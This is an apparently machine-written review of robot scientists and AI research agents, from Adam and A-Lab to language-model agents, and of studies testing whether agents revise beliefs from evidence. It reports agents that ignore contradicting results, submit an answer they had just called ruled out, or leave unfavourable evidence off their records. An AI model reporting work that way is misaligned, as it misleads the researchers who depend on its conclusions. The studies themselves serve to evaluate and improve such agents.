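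The model then predicted how yeast without gene G would behave. If the cell needs E to make some compound, a strain that lacks G should grow poorly, and adding the compound should help this strain more than it helps ordinary yeast. Adam's robots took the strain from a freezer, grew it next to ordinary yeast with and without the compound, and measured how cloudy each well became. Statistical software tested whether the difference in growth fit the hypothesis.

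In 2009, King and colleagues reported that Adam had tested 20 hypotheses about 13 enzymes, and that its experiments supported 12 for which there was no earlier evidence. Losing a gene can slow a cell's growth for many reasons, so poor growth is only indirect evidence, and the researchers also checked some of the conclusions by conventional methods. Each confirmed hypothesis added a fact about yeast but did not change the rules Adam used to form hypotheses. Much work remains on identifying what yeast genes do, and *Investigating uncharacterised genes in Saccharomyces cerevisiae using robot scientists* (2026) compares computational methods for working out the role of a single unknown gene.

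### Eve and the model of the diauxic shift

King's second robot, Eve, searched for drugs. It tested a library of compounds, fitted a statistical model linking chemical structure to activity, and used the model to pick more compounds. Its goal was fixed, so a surprising result could change only which compounds it tested next, whereas for Adam such a result could show that an explanation was false.

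In *Closed-loop cycles of experiment design, execution, and learning accelerate systems biology model*, Coutant, Roper and colleagues (2019) later used Eve to correct a computer model of the genes that control the diauxic shift in yeast. In this shift, yeast that has run out of glucose stops fermenting sugar and starts to respire the alcohol it has made. The model predicts how a strain will grow if it lacks a particular gene.

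The researchers ran three cycles. In the first, programs mined existing data on gene activity and added genes and links to a published model. In the second, software chose 80 genes whose deletion should be informative. One of its tools simulated each gene's activity forward from the model and backward from observed growth, then picked the genes for which the two results had the largest Kullback–Leibler divergence. Eve grew the 80 deletion strains, and another program removed links from the model when doing so made its predictions fit better. As a control, Eve also grew 80 strains with randomly chosen regulatory genes deleted, and the researchers used the results to revise a second copy of the model.

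Both copies predicted the growth of 281 further strains significantly better than the model had before the second cycle. In the third cycle, software selected 81 strains on which the two copies disagreed most. Eve grew them, and the copy that had learned from chosen experiments was significantly more accurate than the other. These results are good evidence of a knowledge gain and show that the choice of experiments contributed to it, but they are not evidence of a capability gain, because the programs that chose the experiments and revised the model did not change.

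The final model had 92 more genes (45 per cent) and 1,048 more interactions (147 per cent) than the published one. The additions must have come from the first cycle's data mining, because the program could only remove links in the second cycle. Eve tested and pruned those additions, so the increases are a poor measure of what was learned from its experiments.

The three cycles that produced the improved yeast model were also only partly automated. Coutant and colleagues expect a good model of a cell to take hundreds or thousands of cycles. King's group designed a larger, newer robot, Genesis, with this in mind. In 2024 its builders said their design goal was to run 1,000 cycles of hypothesis and experiment a day once the robot was complete.

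### Language models join Eve

In *Agentic AI integrated with scientific knowledge*, Brunnsåker, Gower and colleagues (2026) added language models to Eve at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, but most of the hypotheses still come from formal logic. The researchers assembled about 60,000 facts about yeast, and a rule-learning program searched them for patterns, such as "strains without this gene are sensitive to lithium." A statistical model then linked the patterns to amino acid levels that earlier researchers had measured in thousands of yeast strains. This produced 1,933 hypotheses about 16 amino acids.

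For example, yeast strains that are sensitive to lithium tend to contain little arginine, so extra arginine might protect yeast from lithium. Agents built on OpenAI's GPT-4o turned such a hypothesis into an experiment. One wrote several plans, another picked the best, and a third converted it into a form that software could check and robots could run. The robots grew the yeast for 20 hours with and without the stress and the added compound, and then a mass spectrometer measured what the cells contained. Each experiment also included a different amino acid as a control, to show whether any extra nutrient would have the same effect.

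The system ran seven initial experiments on five amino acids, then one more based on an earlier result. It checked the ninth hypothesis against data it already had.

| Added compound | Stress | Predicted effect on resistance | Observed effect | Specific to this compound? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arginine | Caffeine | Lower | Lower | Yes |
| Glutamate | Spermine | Lower | Lower | Yes |
| Glutamate | Formic acid | Lower | Higher | No |
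| Glutamine | Acetic acid | Higher | Lower | No |
| Lysine | Concentrated sucrose | Lower | Higher | Yes |
| Arginine | Lithium | Higher | No clear effect | No |
| Proline | Lactic acid | Higher | No clear effect | No |
| Aminoadipate | Formic acid | Higher | Higher | Yes |
| Proline | Formic acid | Lower | No clear effect | No |

Six of the nine tests showed a clear effect, and the system predicted the direction correctly in three of those six. Random guessing would do as well on average, though six results are too few to measure the system's accuracy. The tests still produced real and new observations, including an interaction between arginine and caffeine, and lysine's protection against sucrose, which was the opposite of what the system had predicted.

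Each hypothesis also assumed that adding a compound would raise its level inside the cells and that this rise would cause the change in resistance. Only the caffeine experiment supported both assumptions. Glutamate made yeast more sensitive to spermine, but glutamate levels inside the cells did not clearly rise, so some other compound may be responsible.

The aminoadipate experiment is the best example of a closed loop in the study. After glutamate gave the wrong result with formic acid, the system looked for compounds whose levels in the stressed cells correlated with better growth. Aminoadipate ranked highest among those the laboratory had in stock. In the follow-up experiment, it partly offset the harm from formic acid, by about 7 per cent for each millimole per litre. But each substance is highly toxic to yeast on its own, so the damage may have been close to its maximum, which would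 make the combination look less harmful than it is. The level of aminoadipate inside the cells also fell instead of rising.

The system stores every hypothesis, plan, language-model query and result, including failures, in a database. As a result, the last hypothesis in the table did not need a new experiment. Proline had served as the control in the aminoadipate test, so the database already showed that it did not make formic acid more harmful.

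People prepared stock solutions and reference samples, sometimes moved plates or carried data between computers, and reviewed each plan for safety. Brunnsåker and colleagues, not the system, also drew the most general lesson, that adding a nutrient often fails to raise its level inside the cell. They suggest modelling how fast compounds flow through the cell as well as how much accumulates. An agent that had learned this itself might form better hypotheses about other nutrients, but the study does not describe the system changing how it forms hypotheses.

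### A-Lab and the dispute over its materials

Identifying a new solid takes more interpretation than measuring whether yeast has grown, which an instrument can do directly. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) describes A-Lab, a laboratory at Berkeley that makes ceramic powders. People selected target compounds that calculations predict to be stable. For each target, a model trained on published recipes proposes up to five combinations of starting powders, and a second model suggests a temperature. Robots mix the powders, heat them for four hours and grind the product. They then measure its X-ray diffraction pattern, a set of peaks that depends on how the atoms are arranged. Machine-learning software compares this pattern with those of known and predicted compounds and estimates how much of each compound the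 product contains.

If no recipe yields more than 50 per cent of the target, an active-learning program proposes new ones. It assumes that solids usually react two at a time, and it avoids intermediate products that leave little energy to drive the final step. For CaFe₂P₂O₉, the iron phosphate that Liu and colleagues used to illustrate their measure of intelligence, the first route formed two intermediates that left only 8 millielectronvolts per atom for the last step. The program found a route through a different intermediate that left 77 millielectronvolts per atom, and the yield rose by about 70 per cent.

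The original paper reported 41 new materials from 58 targets in 17 days, and 43 with some human help. Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, examined all 43 and concluded that none was new. Their main objection concerns disorder, in which different metals are scattered at random over the same crystal sites instead of occupying separate sites in a regular order. The calculations behind A-Lab's targets include only ordered crystals, while many real compounds are disordered. The ordered and disordered versions of a compound can have nearly the same diffraction pattern, especially if the metals have similar numbers of electrons. Leeman and colleagues think that two thirds of the claimed successes were probably disordered compounds that chemists already knew. In other cases, a known compound or a mixture of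 known compounds fit the pattern better than the target did.

They also fault the reasoning A-Lab used to identify its materials. Its analysis looked for evidence that the target was present, but claiming a new material also requires ruling out every known material that could plausibly form from the same ingredients. When diffraction cannot distinguish two candidates, this requires other measurements.

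In a January 2026 *Author Correction* to the A-Lab paper, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues explain that they had meant "new to the prediction platform, not necessarily new to science." They removed one target that had mistakenly been in the training data and reanalyzed the other patterns by hand. They confirmed 36 of the 40 remaining successes and judged the other four inconclusive. The corrected success rate is 36 of 57, or 63 per cent.

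Under the corrected paper's definition, a synthesis is successful if it produces either the ordered or a partly disordered version of the target. The same sample can therefore count as a success for A-Lab and as a known material for its critics. A-Lab made most of the compounds it aimed for by this broader definition, but the claim that it discovered dozens of new materials no longer stands.

The closed loop also contributed less than the headline rate implies. Recipes from the models trained on published work produced 30 of the 36 successes, and only the other six depended on active learning. Fixing some of the failures took actions that the program could not choose. The researchers reground two sets of products by hand and heated them to higher temperatures, and both targets formed. People also had to trace three failures to errors in the calculations that had predicted the targets to be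 stable, because the software could only look for better recipes.

### When a loop learns from a wrong label

A mistaken identification in a discovery loop can affect which experiments happen next, whereas a human reader can discard one in a finished paper. A-Lab records the reactions it observes, and it recorded 88 during the 17 days. If a new recipe leads to intermediates already on record, the program infers the rest of the reaction and does not test the recipe at higher temperatures. This can cut the number of possible recipes by up to 80 per cent.

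Suppose that the software misidentifies an intermediate as iron phosphate (FePO₄), and A-Lab's records include an earlier reaction in which FePO₄ did not lead to the target. A-Lab would then abandon the recipe without running the experiment that could reveal the error, even if the real intermediate would have turned into the target at a higher temperature. If the software instead reported a false success, A-Lab would stop working on that target and keep a recipe that does not make it.

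Errors also add up when the program combines several stored reactions. If one label in ten were wrong, about nine of the 88 reactions would be false. An inference that relied on two of the 88 would then have a 19 per cent chance of using at least one false reaction, assuming the errors were independent. The one-in-ten rate is only an illustration, because nobody has published A-Lab's real error rate for intermediates.

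Repeating a measurement helps with random errors, but if the software lacks the right structure to compare with, it will assign the same wrong label every time. The agent that had to choose between hypotheses A and B, both wrong, had the same problem. A better safeguard is to store the raw diffraction pattern with every label. The A-Lab researchers could correct their paper because they still had the patterns, and an agent could likewise use saved patterns to revise its stored labels when its analysis software improves.

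### Robin and the people at the bench

Robin, a group of language-model agents from the nonprofit FutureHouse, did the reading and reasoning while people did the laboratory work (Ghareeb et al., *Nature*, 2026). The researchers asked it for treatments for dry age-related macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness. Based on the literature, Robin proposed helping a layer of cells behind the retina clear away debris and suggested drugs that might do this.

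People tested the drugs on cultured cells and gave the data back to Robin. Its analysis agent identified one drug that increased the uptake of debris, and Robin proposed measuring gene activity in treated cells to find out why. This experiment pointed to ABCA1, a protein that pumps fats out of cells. Robin then suggested more drugs. One of them, ripasudil, which doctors already use for another eye disease, also increased uptake.

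Experimental results shaped Robin's next proposals, but the loop was not strictly closed because people ran every experiment and returned the data to Robin. The drug has not yet passed the usual preclinical and clinical tests for this disease. Much of the reasoning combined known facts about drugs and cell biology, which can be useful when nobody has connected them before. The experiment on gene activity is more interesting for a study of learning because it was designed to find out why a drug worked, not only which drug worked best.

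### Two agents on optical benches

Optics suits fully closed-loop experiments because software can change a light pattern and photograph the result without anyone handling a sample. *End-to-end autonomous scientific discovery on a real optical platform* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes Qiushi Discovery Engine, a system of language-model agents that controls a laser, a beam-shaping device and cameras. A diffuser scrambles the light into a complicated speckle pattern. Four main agents plan, develop methods, run experiments and criticize the conclusions.

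In its most open-ended study, the researchers gave it only the theme "optical computing for artificial intelligence." It worked for 21 hours and made 3,242 calls to language models. It first explored using the diffuser to turn a single input into a random-looking code. At step 39 it judged this too close to existing work and began studying pairs of inputs instead.

Suppose that two beams with fields E₁ and E₂ arrive at the camera together. The camera records intensity, which is the square of the total field:

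|E₁ + E₂|² = |E₁|² + |E₂|² + 2 Re(E₁* E₂),

where E₁* is the complex conjugate of E₁ and Re means the real part. The last term depends on both inputs at once. The system isolated it by repeating the measurement with four different phase shifts between the beams. Language models need a similar operation, called attention, to score how strongly two pieces of text relate to each other, so the system proposed using light for part of this calculation.

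It tested the idea in two experiments. The first required recognizing whether exactly one of two inputs was "on," which is impossible if each input contributes separately to the answer. The optical signal contained the necessary information. The second used eight inputs in different categories. The signal preserved three kinds of relation between the inputs, while each of two simpler representations lost one. Yang and colleagues call this a previously unreported physical mechanism. The interference term is standard physics, so the novelty more plausibly lies in the proposed use and the supporting measurements.

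Two examples show revision during the research. The system developed four research directions before one was selected for refinement, though it is unclear from the account of the study whether an agent or a person selected it. In an earlier study, which reproduced a published experiment on focusing light, the critic agent decided that the data did not support a stronger claim about reconstructing images. The system ran another experiment, got a negative result and limited its conclusion accordingly.

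*Socratic agents for autonomous scientific discovery in high-dimensional physical systems* (Zeng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes AHOIS, a system that makes this sort of criticism central. It runs experiments with multimode fibres, which are glass fibres that carry light in many patterns at once, so that it emerges as speckle. The researchers asked, in effect, what else the equipment could do, and one agent suggested that speckle from light scattered back by an object might identify the object without an image. A critic agent, which may ask questions but not propose answers, asked whether the signal might reflect only the total amount of light. The first agent then set three conditions: different objects must give different signals, the signals must vary in many independent ways, and the detector must not be saturated or nearly dark.

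The measurements met all three conditions. Using 256 light readings per object, a small neural network then correctly classified 77 per cent of handwritten digits and 83 per cent of clothing items. Guessing would give 10 per cent, so the signals carried information about the objects. In this case, questioning changed the hypothesis before the experiment, and the results agreed with the revised hypothesis.

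Zeng and colleagues also compared their critic, which only asked questions, with a generic reviewer, a critic that could give direct corrections, and no critic. The version with the question-only critic produced the most physically consistent explanations and the fewest invalid plans. This is useful evidence about harness design, but every version started with the same experience. A human supervisor could veto unsafe actions or correct plans. In a separate attempt to reproduce a published method, the agents tested the procedure on a small scale, and researchers then collected most of the data.

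### Who did what

The table separates the people's work from the machines'. "Software" here means programs other than language-model agents.

| System | Chose the question | Formed the hypothesis | Ran the experiment | Interpreted the result | Chose the next step | Kept afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | People | Software | Robots | Software, with some checks by people | Software | Gene functions and a formal record of the experiments |
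| Eve, yeast model (2019) | People | Software | Robots | Software | Software, with people linking some steps | A revised yeast model and the data |
| Eve with language models (2026) | People set the scope, software chose within it | Software | Agents planned, robots ran it, people moved some plates and checked safety | Software | Software | Hypotheses, plans, queries and results, including failures |
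| A-Lab | People chose the targets | Software proposed recipes | Robots | Software, later rechecked by people | Software | 88 observed reactions |
| Robin | People chose the disease | Agents | People | Agents | Agents proposed, people carried it out | Findings for the next round |
| Qiushi Discovery Engine | People set a theme, agents chose within it | Agents | Agents, through instrument APIs | Agents | Agents, except that the source of one selection is unclear | Notes, scripts, data and lessons from finished studies |
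| AHOIS | People gave an open prompt | Agents | Agents, with people collecting most data in one study | Agents, with a supervisor's comments | Agents, subject to a human veto | A log of hypotheses, plans and results |

The agents of 2026 have more say in choosing their research questions than Adam did, but this freedom does not mean that they learn more from their results. A-Lab ran 353 recipes with very little help, but a failed recipe could change only how it tried to make a target material that people had already chosen. Coutant's group had to connect some of the steps in Eve's experiments themselves, yet the results led to a revised model of how yeast works that made better predictions.

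The distinction is not always clear, because a search for a better recipe may use an explanation. A-Lab's program chose recipes partly by using its record of which solids react, which is knowledge about chemistry. But it never revised its two assumptions about how solids react, or the calculation that made a target look stable. One can check whether a loop revises its explanations by looking at what it does when several experiments fail for the same reason. In A-Lab's case, people identified the reason and changed the procedure.

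### The comparison that is missing

According to *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026), a controlled physical experiment can show that a system works in a particular apparatus, but it typically leaves open whether the system will work at larger scale, without supervision for long periods, or with other instruments. These demonstrations also leave a gap in the evidence for self-improvement, because none of them tested whether an experienced agent does better on new problems than a copy without that experience. Only the 2019 yeast study measured predictions on new experiments before and after the loop had learned something, and it tested the yeast model, not the system's skill at research.

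Qiushi Discovery Engine completed its second study faster than its first, but this is not clear evidence that the system improved with experience. The first study took 50 steps and about six hours. The second, which tested a theory about how the coherence of light limits its transmission, took 38 steps and about three hours. The system had its experience from the first study available during the second, and Yang and colleagues describe a process that turns finished studies into reusable lessons. Those lessons may have made the second study faster, but the two studies addressed different questions, and the second may have needed less work.

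Comparing copies with and without the stored lessons would need little extra equipment. If each copy tried twenty new optical problems, the 40 attempts would take about five days on the bench at three hours each. It would be harder to find twenty problems of suitable difficulty and have physicists judge the answers without knowing which copy produced them. A-Lab could run a similar test on new compounds by giving one copy of the program its 88 reactions and hiding them from the other, if someone first checked that the labels were right.

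## Studies of agents' reasoning: do they revise their beliefs?

An agent can learn from its experiments only if the results change what it believes, and a right answer is poor evidence that they did. Many amylases bind calcium, and this fact appears often in the text used to train language models, so the agent in the amylase example could have given the right explanation without heating any wells. It could also have run the test, misread the plate and still reached the right answer. Nobody would notice either problem until the agent studied an enzyme that doesn't fit the usual pattern.

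*Correct Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, a 2026 position paper, reports on a coding agent that tried to rediscover a known way of telling particles apart in a physics simulation. In 4 of 20 attempts with the main model, and 4 of 8 with two other models, the agent reached a result that looked right, but its reasoning was wrong and failed when conditions changed.

To find out whether an agent used its evidence, researchers can read the record of its reasoning, or change the evidence and see whether the answer changes.

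### Labelling the steps of an investigation

*AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues, 2026) examines more than 25,000 agent runs in eight scientific domains. Four domains mainly require the agent to carry out a known procedure: simulating molecules, building models of catalyst surfaces, training a machine-learning model and operating an atomic force microscope. A fifth, planning a chemical synthesis, requires searching through many possible routes. The other three require the agent to form hypotheses: working out a molecule's structure from its spectra, identifying unknown ions in a solution, and inferring a hidden network of resistors from electrical measurements.

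The researchers tested OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-OSS-120B and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, each in two simple harnesses. In ReAct, the model writes its reasoning and tool commands in a single stream of text. In structured tool calling, the model provider's software extracts each command. Claude did best in most domains. With ReAct, it built every catalyst surface correctly, but its average score for identifying ions fell from 0.60 with three to five candidate ions to 0.28 with fifteen or more.

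To study the reasoning itself, the researchers selected 626 traces, the step-by-step records of what an agent thought, did and observed. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 label each step as a hypothesis, test, evidence, judgement, update or commitment, and link steps that depended on each other. For example, it linked a test to the evidence the test produced, and linked that evidence to a hypothesis it contradicted. If a piece of evidence leads to no later step, the agent has ignored it. The table gives the percentage of traces that contain each pattern.

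| Pattern | All traces | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-4o | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent ignored evidence it had gathered | 68 | 81 | 77 | 35 |
| Agent never updated a belief | 71 | 57 | 78 | 82 |
| Agent left a hypothesis untested | 53 | 48 | 44 | 72 |
| Agent revised a belief after a refutation | 26 | 41 | 21 | 13 |
| Agent tested one hypothesis in several independent ways | 7 | 13 | 2 | 6 |

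The figures for each model come from a table in the paper's appendix. The appendix's text gives much lower rates of revision, 4 per cent for Claude and 1 per cent for GPT-4o, but the table is more likely to be right because it fits the overall averages.

In one trace, Claude proposed a structure for an unknown molecule and simulated its spectrum. The simulated spectrum showed a signal from six hydrogen atoms where the measured spectrum showed a signal from three. Claude wrote that this ruled the structure out, then blamed the simulation and submitted the structure anyway. In another trace, it retrieved a list of 20 possible molecules that included the correct one, but never used the list and guessed at structures one by one.

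Ríos-García and colleagues also found that the agents reasoned in much the same way whatever the task required. They ignored evidence in 60 per cent of traces in domains that depend on hypotheses, and in 82 per cent in domains where they only had to follow a procedure. They rarely tested a hypothesis in several ways in either kind of domain.

The researchers also tested whether a good start would help, by replaying part of an earlier run and letting the agent continue from there. In the machine-learning task, one or two successful steps were enough to raise the success rate above normal. In the tasks on spectra, ions and chemical syntheses, agents improved only when they received all but the last one or two steps of a successful run. When they received the late steps of a failed run, their success rate on spectra and ions fell to 12 per cent or less. An agent that continues from its own records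 could therefore get stuck in an earlier mistake.

### How far to trust the labels

All three models are out of date, and the results may not hold for newer ones. In the percentages, a trace counts as ignoring evidence if a single result goes unused, so a long trace has more chances to fail. Claude, the most successful model, also made the most tool calls, which could help explain why it ignored evidence most often. Some results, such as a list of files, may not need any further thought.

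The figure of 71 per cent for traces without an update has a similar problem. Even an ideal reasoner would produce some of these traces, because an agent whose first hypothesis is correct has nothing to revise. The share of traces in which an agent met a contradiction and failed to resolve it is more revealing. It was 23 per cent for Claude, 24 per cent for GPT-4o and 8 per cent for GPT-OSS-120B.

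Using Claude to label the traces adds another source of error. Three experts reviewed its work on 25 traces and agreed with 95.7 per cent of it, slightly more than they agreed with each other. But they were checking the labels and links Claude had made, so their agreement gives little information about any it missed. Claude had instructions to omit uncertain links, and it read only 20 messages at a time. Either could make evidence look ignored when the agent had used it much later or without mentioning it. The 68 per cent is probably too high, although failures like the one with the six hydrogen atoms are clear enough.

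These studies also have a limit that better labelling would not remove, because a model may use a result without mentioning it, or write about a result that had no effect on its answer.

### Changing the evidence behind an answer

*Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* (Zhang and Li, October 2026) avoids this problem by ignoring what the agent writes about its reasoning and looking mainly at its answers. The experiment used 18 multiple-choice questions about datasets that record gene activity in individual cells, with several versions of each dataset. One version shuffled the order of cells and genes and changed identifiers, which should not affect the answer. Another removed the evidence for the right answer, and a third altered the data to support a different option. A statistical check confirmed what each version supported. Every run started afresh, without access to the web or the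 other versions.

One question is which gene identifies endothelial cells, the cells that line blood vessels, in tendon tissue. The answer is PECAM1. For the second version, Zhang and Li deleted PECAM1 from the data, and for the third they swapped its values with those of another option, PAX7. Claude Opus 5.5 noticed that PECAM1 was missing, chose it anyway as "the only option left," and received full marks.

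Zhang and Li propose a stricter measure called evidence-grounded accuracy. Let a(E), a(W) and a(R) be the agent's answers with the original data, with the evidence withdrawn and with the evidence reversed. If c is the right answer for the original data and c′ the one that the reversed data support, then

evidence-grounded accuracy = P[a(E) = c, and a(W) ≠ a(E) or the agent reports that the evidence is missing, and a(R) = c′].

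An agent gets credit only if it meets all three conditions. On the PECAM1 question, all 16 runs chose the right gene with the original data (100 per cent ordinary accuracy), but only three also met the other conditions (19 per cent evidence-grounded accuracy).

The table gives the results for all 18 questions as percentages. Claude models ran in Anthropic's harness, Claude Code, and GPT models ran in OpenAI's Codex CLI. Biomni is a separate harness for biomedical research.

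| Agent | Correct with data | Correct without data | Benchmark credit after withdrawal | Followed reversed evidence | Evidence-grounded accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 98 | 85 | 85 | 59 | 35 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 100 | 89 | 89 | 52 | 31 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 87 | 74 | 56 | 72 | 56 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 100 | 81 | 81 | 65 | 33 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 94 | 80 | 78 | 63 | 35 |
| Biomni with Claude Sonnet 5 | 100 | not tested | 72 | 67 | 39 |

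The harmless edits left 98 per cent of the Claude agents' answers unchanged, the same share as when Zhang and Li repeated a run, so the answers varied little by chance. Yet after the evidence was gone, these agents still earned 77 per cent of the benchmark's credit on average. Their average accuracy was 95 per cent, but their evidence-grounded accuracy was only 41 per cent.

The 77 per cent partly reflects the format of the questions, because an agent that has to pick one of four genes may reasonably fall back on what it knows. When Zhang and Li added the option that the data were insufficient, the Claude agents chose it in 57 per cent of runs with withdrawn evidence and never when the data were intact. The benchmark's credit fell to 31 per cent. However, even without this option, every agent could say in a separate field that the data did not support an answer, and the Claude agents did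 so in only 35 per cent of runs with withdrawn evidence.

It can also be reasonable to reject reversed evidence, because by Bayes' rule a strong enough prior belief should survive one surprising dataset. Sonnet, for example, found that a gene known from the eye's rod cells was most active in cone cells, concluded that someone had mislabelled the data, and kept the textbook answer. But most runs that kept the original answer never mentioned a conflict, so they don't show an agent weighing the data against its prior knowledge.

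The best evidence of what went wrong comes from ten questions in which Zhang and Li replaced every gene name with a meaningless code. The Claude agents answered 91 per cent correctly with the data, but only 27 per cent without it. They followed reversed evidence in 93 per cent of runs, compared with 58 per cent when the names were visible. The agents could evidently analyze the data, but often gave the familiar answer when they recognized the genes. An agent with this habit may do well on an unfamiliar material but overlook a result that contradicts a textbook.

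A second model that grades the agent's work may not catch the problem. When Zhang and Li gave such a judge the original answer key, a run that followed reversed evidence had only a 12 per cent chance of scoring higher than one that did not. The chance rose to 83 per cent when they told the judge to give low scores to answers that the agent's own analysis did not support.

The figures for individual models are rough because the experiment used only 18 questions. For Opus, the 95 per cent confidence interval for following reversed evidence runs from 39 to 80 per cent. Because each run starts fresh, the experiment compares the influence of data with that of knowledge from training. It does not test whether an agent gives up a hypothesis it formed earlier in the same investigation.

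### Is the model or the harness at fault?

Ríos-García and colleagues conclude that failures of belief revision come mainly from the model and that better harnesses alone cannot repair them. They gave each model questions on the knowledge and reasoning that each domain requires, estimated its abilities from the answers, and used these estimates to predict its success on the main tasks. Of the variance in success that their statistical model could explain, reasoning ability accounted for 41.4 per cent, the domain and breadth of the task for 30.1 per cent, and the harness for 1.5 per cent. If they are right, a laboratory that uses somebody else's model can do little about these failures.

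The 1.5 per cent is weak support for that conclusion because it concerns success on tasks, not belief revision. The traces labelled by Claude all came from ReAct, so they cannot show whether the harness affects revision. Both harnesses were also very simple, and neither kept a separate record of hypotheses or had a step that made the agent check them.

Even these two harnesses sometimes produced very different results. GPT-OSS-120B built none of the catalyst surfaces correctly with ReAct and all of them with structured tool calling. The statistical model has no term for how well a given language model works with a given harness, so it could not attribute such differences to the pairing. In a separate set of 773 traces that experts labelled by hand, Claude recognized a dead end and changed course 77 times with ReAct and 44 times with tool calling. These are raw counts, but they suggest the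 harness may affect how an agent reasons.

*Model or Scaffold?* (2026) reports similar calculations for coding agents, *MedicalHarness* (2026) for medical agents, and *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) for three open-weight models on coding tasks.

| Study | Comparison | Share due to model | Share due to harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ríos-García and colleagues | 3 models, 2 harnesses, science | 41.4% (reasoning ability) | 1.5% |
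| *Model or Scaffold?* | Models and harnesses that overlap across runs, coding | 81% | 14% |
| *MedicalHarness* | 5 models, 5 harnesses, medicine | 58% | 12% |
| *SWE-Bench Pro V2* | 3 models, 3 harnesses, coding | 2.7% | 0.3% |

The studies define variance differently, so their percentages are not directly comparable, but the model matters more than the harness in all four. The model's share depends heavily on which models the researchers choose. It is small when they compare three models of similar ability and large when they compare GPT-4o with a much stronger model. On the memory tasks in *MedicalHarness*, the harness mattered more than the model among the three main models, which is relevant to agents meant to learn from experience.

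The harness can also have a large effect in individual cases even when its average share is small. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites a case in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68 per cent in one harness and 34 per cent in another. The effect may shrink as models improve. According to *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores on a coding benchmark ranged from 33.6 to 53.6 per cent across harnesses, while scores for the later Claude Opus 4 and 4.5 ranged only from 73.2 to 77.6 per cent.

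### Making the agent record its beliefs

*Toward Auditable AI Scientists* (Takahara and Mizoguchi, July 2026) describes a harness designed for belief revision. Under its Hypothesis Evolution Protocol, the agent enters each hypothesis in a permanent register, along with its probability and an observation that could test it. The agent can change the probability only by attaching evidence and explaining the change. If the evidence is a computation or an analysis, the agent must also certify that the result is trustworthy. The software lets the agent mark a hypothesis as supported only at a probability of at least 0.8, and as refuted only at 0.2 or less. The agent can shelve a hypothesis that it cannot test further, but it cannot delete anything.

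The researchers asked the agent which crystal structures a fixed computer model of atomic forces predicts to be most stable for different families of compounds, and why. For one family, the double perovskites, the agent gave a well-known electronic effect a 50 per cent chance of explaining part of the pattern. After its tests, this fell to 14 per cent. The agent then proposed a related explanation at 58 per cent, and turned to other ideas when that fell to 18 per cent. A reader can trace each change to a specific piece of evidence.

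Takahara and Mizoguchi compared this agent with one that plans, acts and revises its plan, running each three times with GPT-5.5. Of the planning agent's classified steps, 83 per cent were tests and none were belief updates. The agent with the protocol updated a belief immediately after 78 per cent of its evidence steps. But only this agent had a tool for recording beliefs and instructions to use it, so the difference partly reflects its use of the tool.

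The study does not show whether the protocol leads to better conclusions. The agent checked its final rules by predicting the structures of compounds it had not yet examined, but Takahara and Mizoguchi do not report whether the planning agent's rules predicted them any worse. The comparison would be fairly easy, because the same model of atomic forces could supply the right answers for both agents.

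The protocol also relies on the agent to report and judge evidence fairly. The agent estimates its own probabilities instead of calculating them with Bayes' rule, and it decides whether evidence is valid. It could ignore an unfavourable result by not attaching it to a hypothesis. In one run with the older model GPT-4.1, the agent proposed three hypotheses and ran computations, but never attached the results to any of them. Even with GPT-5.5, every hypothesis that started with a probability above 0.7 ended as supported. Takahara and Mizoguchi acknowledge that the agent may not have tested these hypotheses rigorously enough. Hypotheses formed by merging earlier ones started at 0.81 on average, already above the threshold for support.

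Simulated worlds provide better evidence that keeping track of beliefs can improve conclusions, since EpiCompass scored lower without its belief updates. But EpiCompass and EvoBelief also check the agent's beliefs. The code in EpiCompass checks every hypothesis against all the data, so the agent cannot leave out an inconvenient result. In EvoBelief, a belief must pass a test before it becomes a rule. *EvoSCM* (2026) represents hypotheses as causal models that a computer can run, so an experiment can contradict a specific prediction. Adding such checks to the Hypothesis Evolution Protocol would make its record more trustworthy, though people can already use the record to find out where an investigation went wrong.

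### Twelve models with similar hypotheses

Careful revision will not help much if the agent never thinks of the right hypothesis. Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, argue that training makes this likely. They accept that agents are useful collaborators, and that they can be more independent in mathematics, where a computer can check a proof in seconds. Their argument concerns the natural sciences and rests on four claims:

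- Researchers who use AI favor problems that are easy to measure and have plenty of data, so important but awkward questions get less attention.
- Published papers leave out most failed experiments and much of the practical knowledge of laboratory work, so models cannot learn these from them.
- Training on human preferences pushes models toward familiar answers.
- Most scientific benchmarks reward a single correct prediction and do not test whether a physical result changes the next one.

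To look for evidence of the third claim, Bisht and colleagues gave 12 models from Anthropic, Google, Moonshot AI and OpenAI the text of 50 papers on materials and 52 on biology. Each model proposed a new hypothesis ten times for each paper. Another model converted each hypothesis into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and the researchers measured how similar the vectors were. A similarity score of 1 means two vectors point in the same direction.

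For the materials papers, two hypotheses about the same paper had an average similarity of 0.72 when they came from the same model and 0.64 when they came from different companies' models. For the biology papers, the figures were 0.76 and 0.69. Hypotheses about different papers scored only 0.39 in materials and 0.30 in biology. The researchers also estimated that, on the materials papers, ten hypotheses from one model contained 2.9 distinct ideas, while ten from ten different models contained 3.6. Asking several models therefore adds only modest variety.

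The test does not show that human scientists would do better, because none took part. The instructions asked for a hypothesis based on a gap identified in the paper, and ten scientists who read the same paper might well pick the same gap. The similarity measure is also crude, since it would probably give a high score to "calcium stabilizes the enzyme" and "calcium destabilizes the enzyme", although they predict opposite experimental results. The researchers did not test the models before and after preference training, so they say only that the results are consistent with their explanation.

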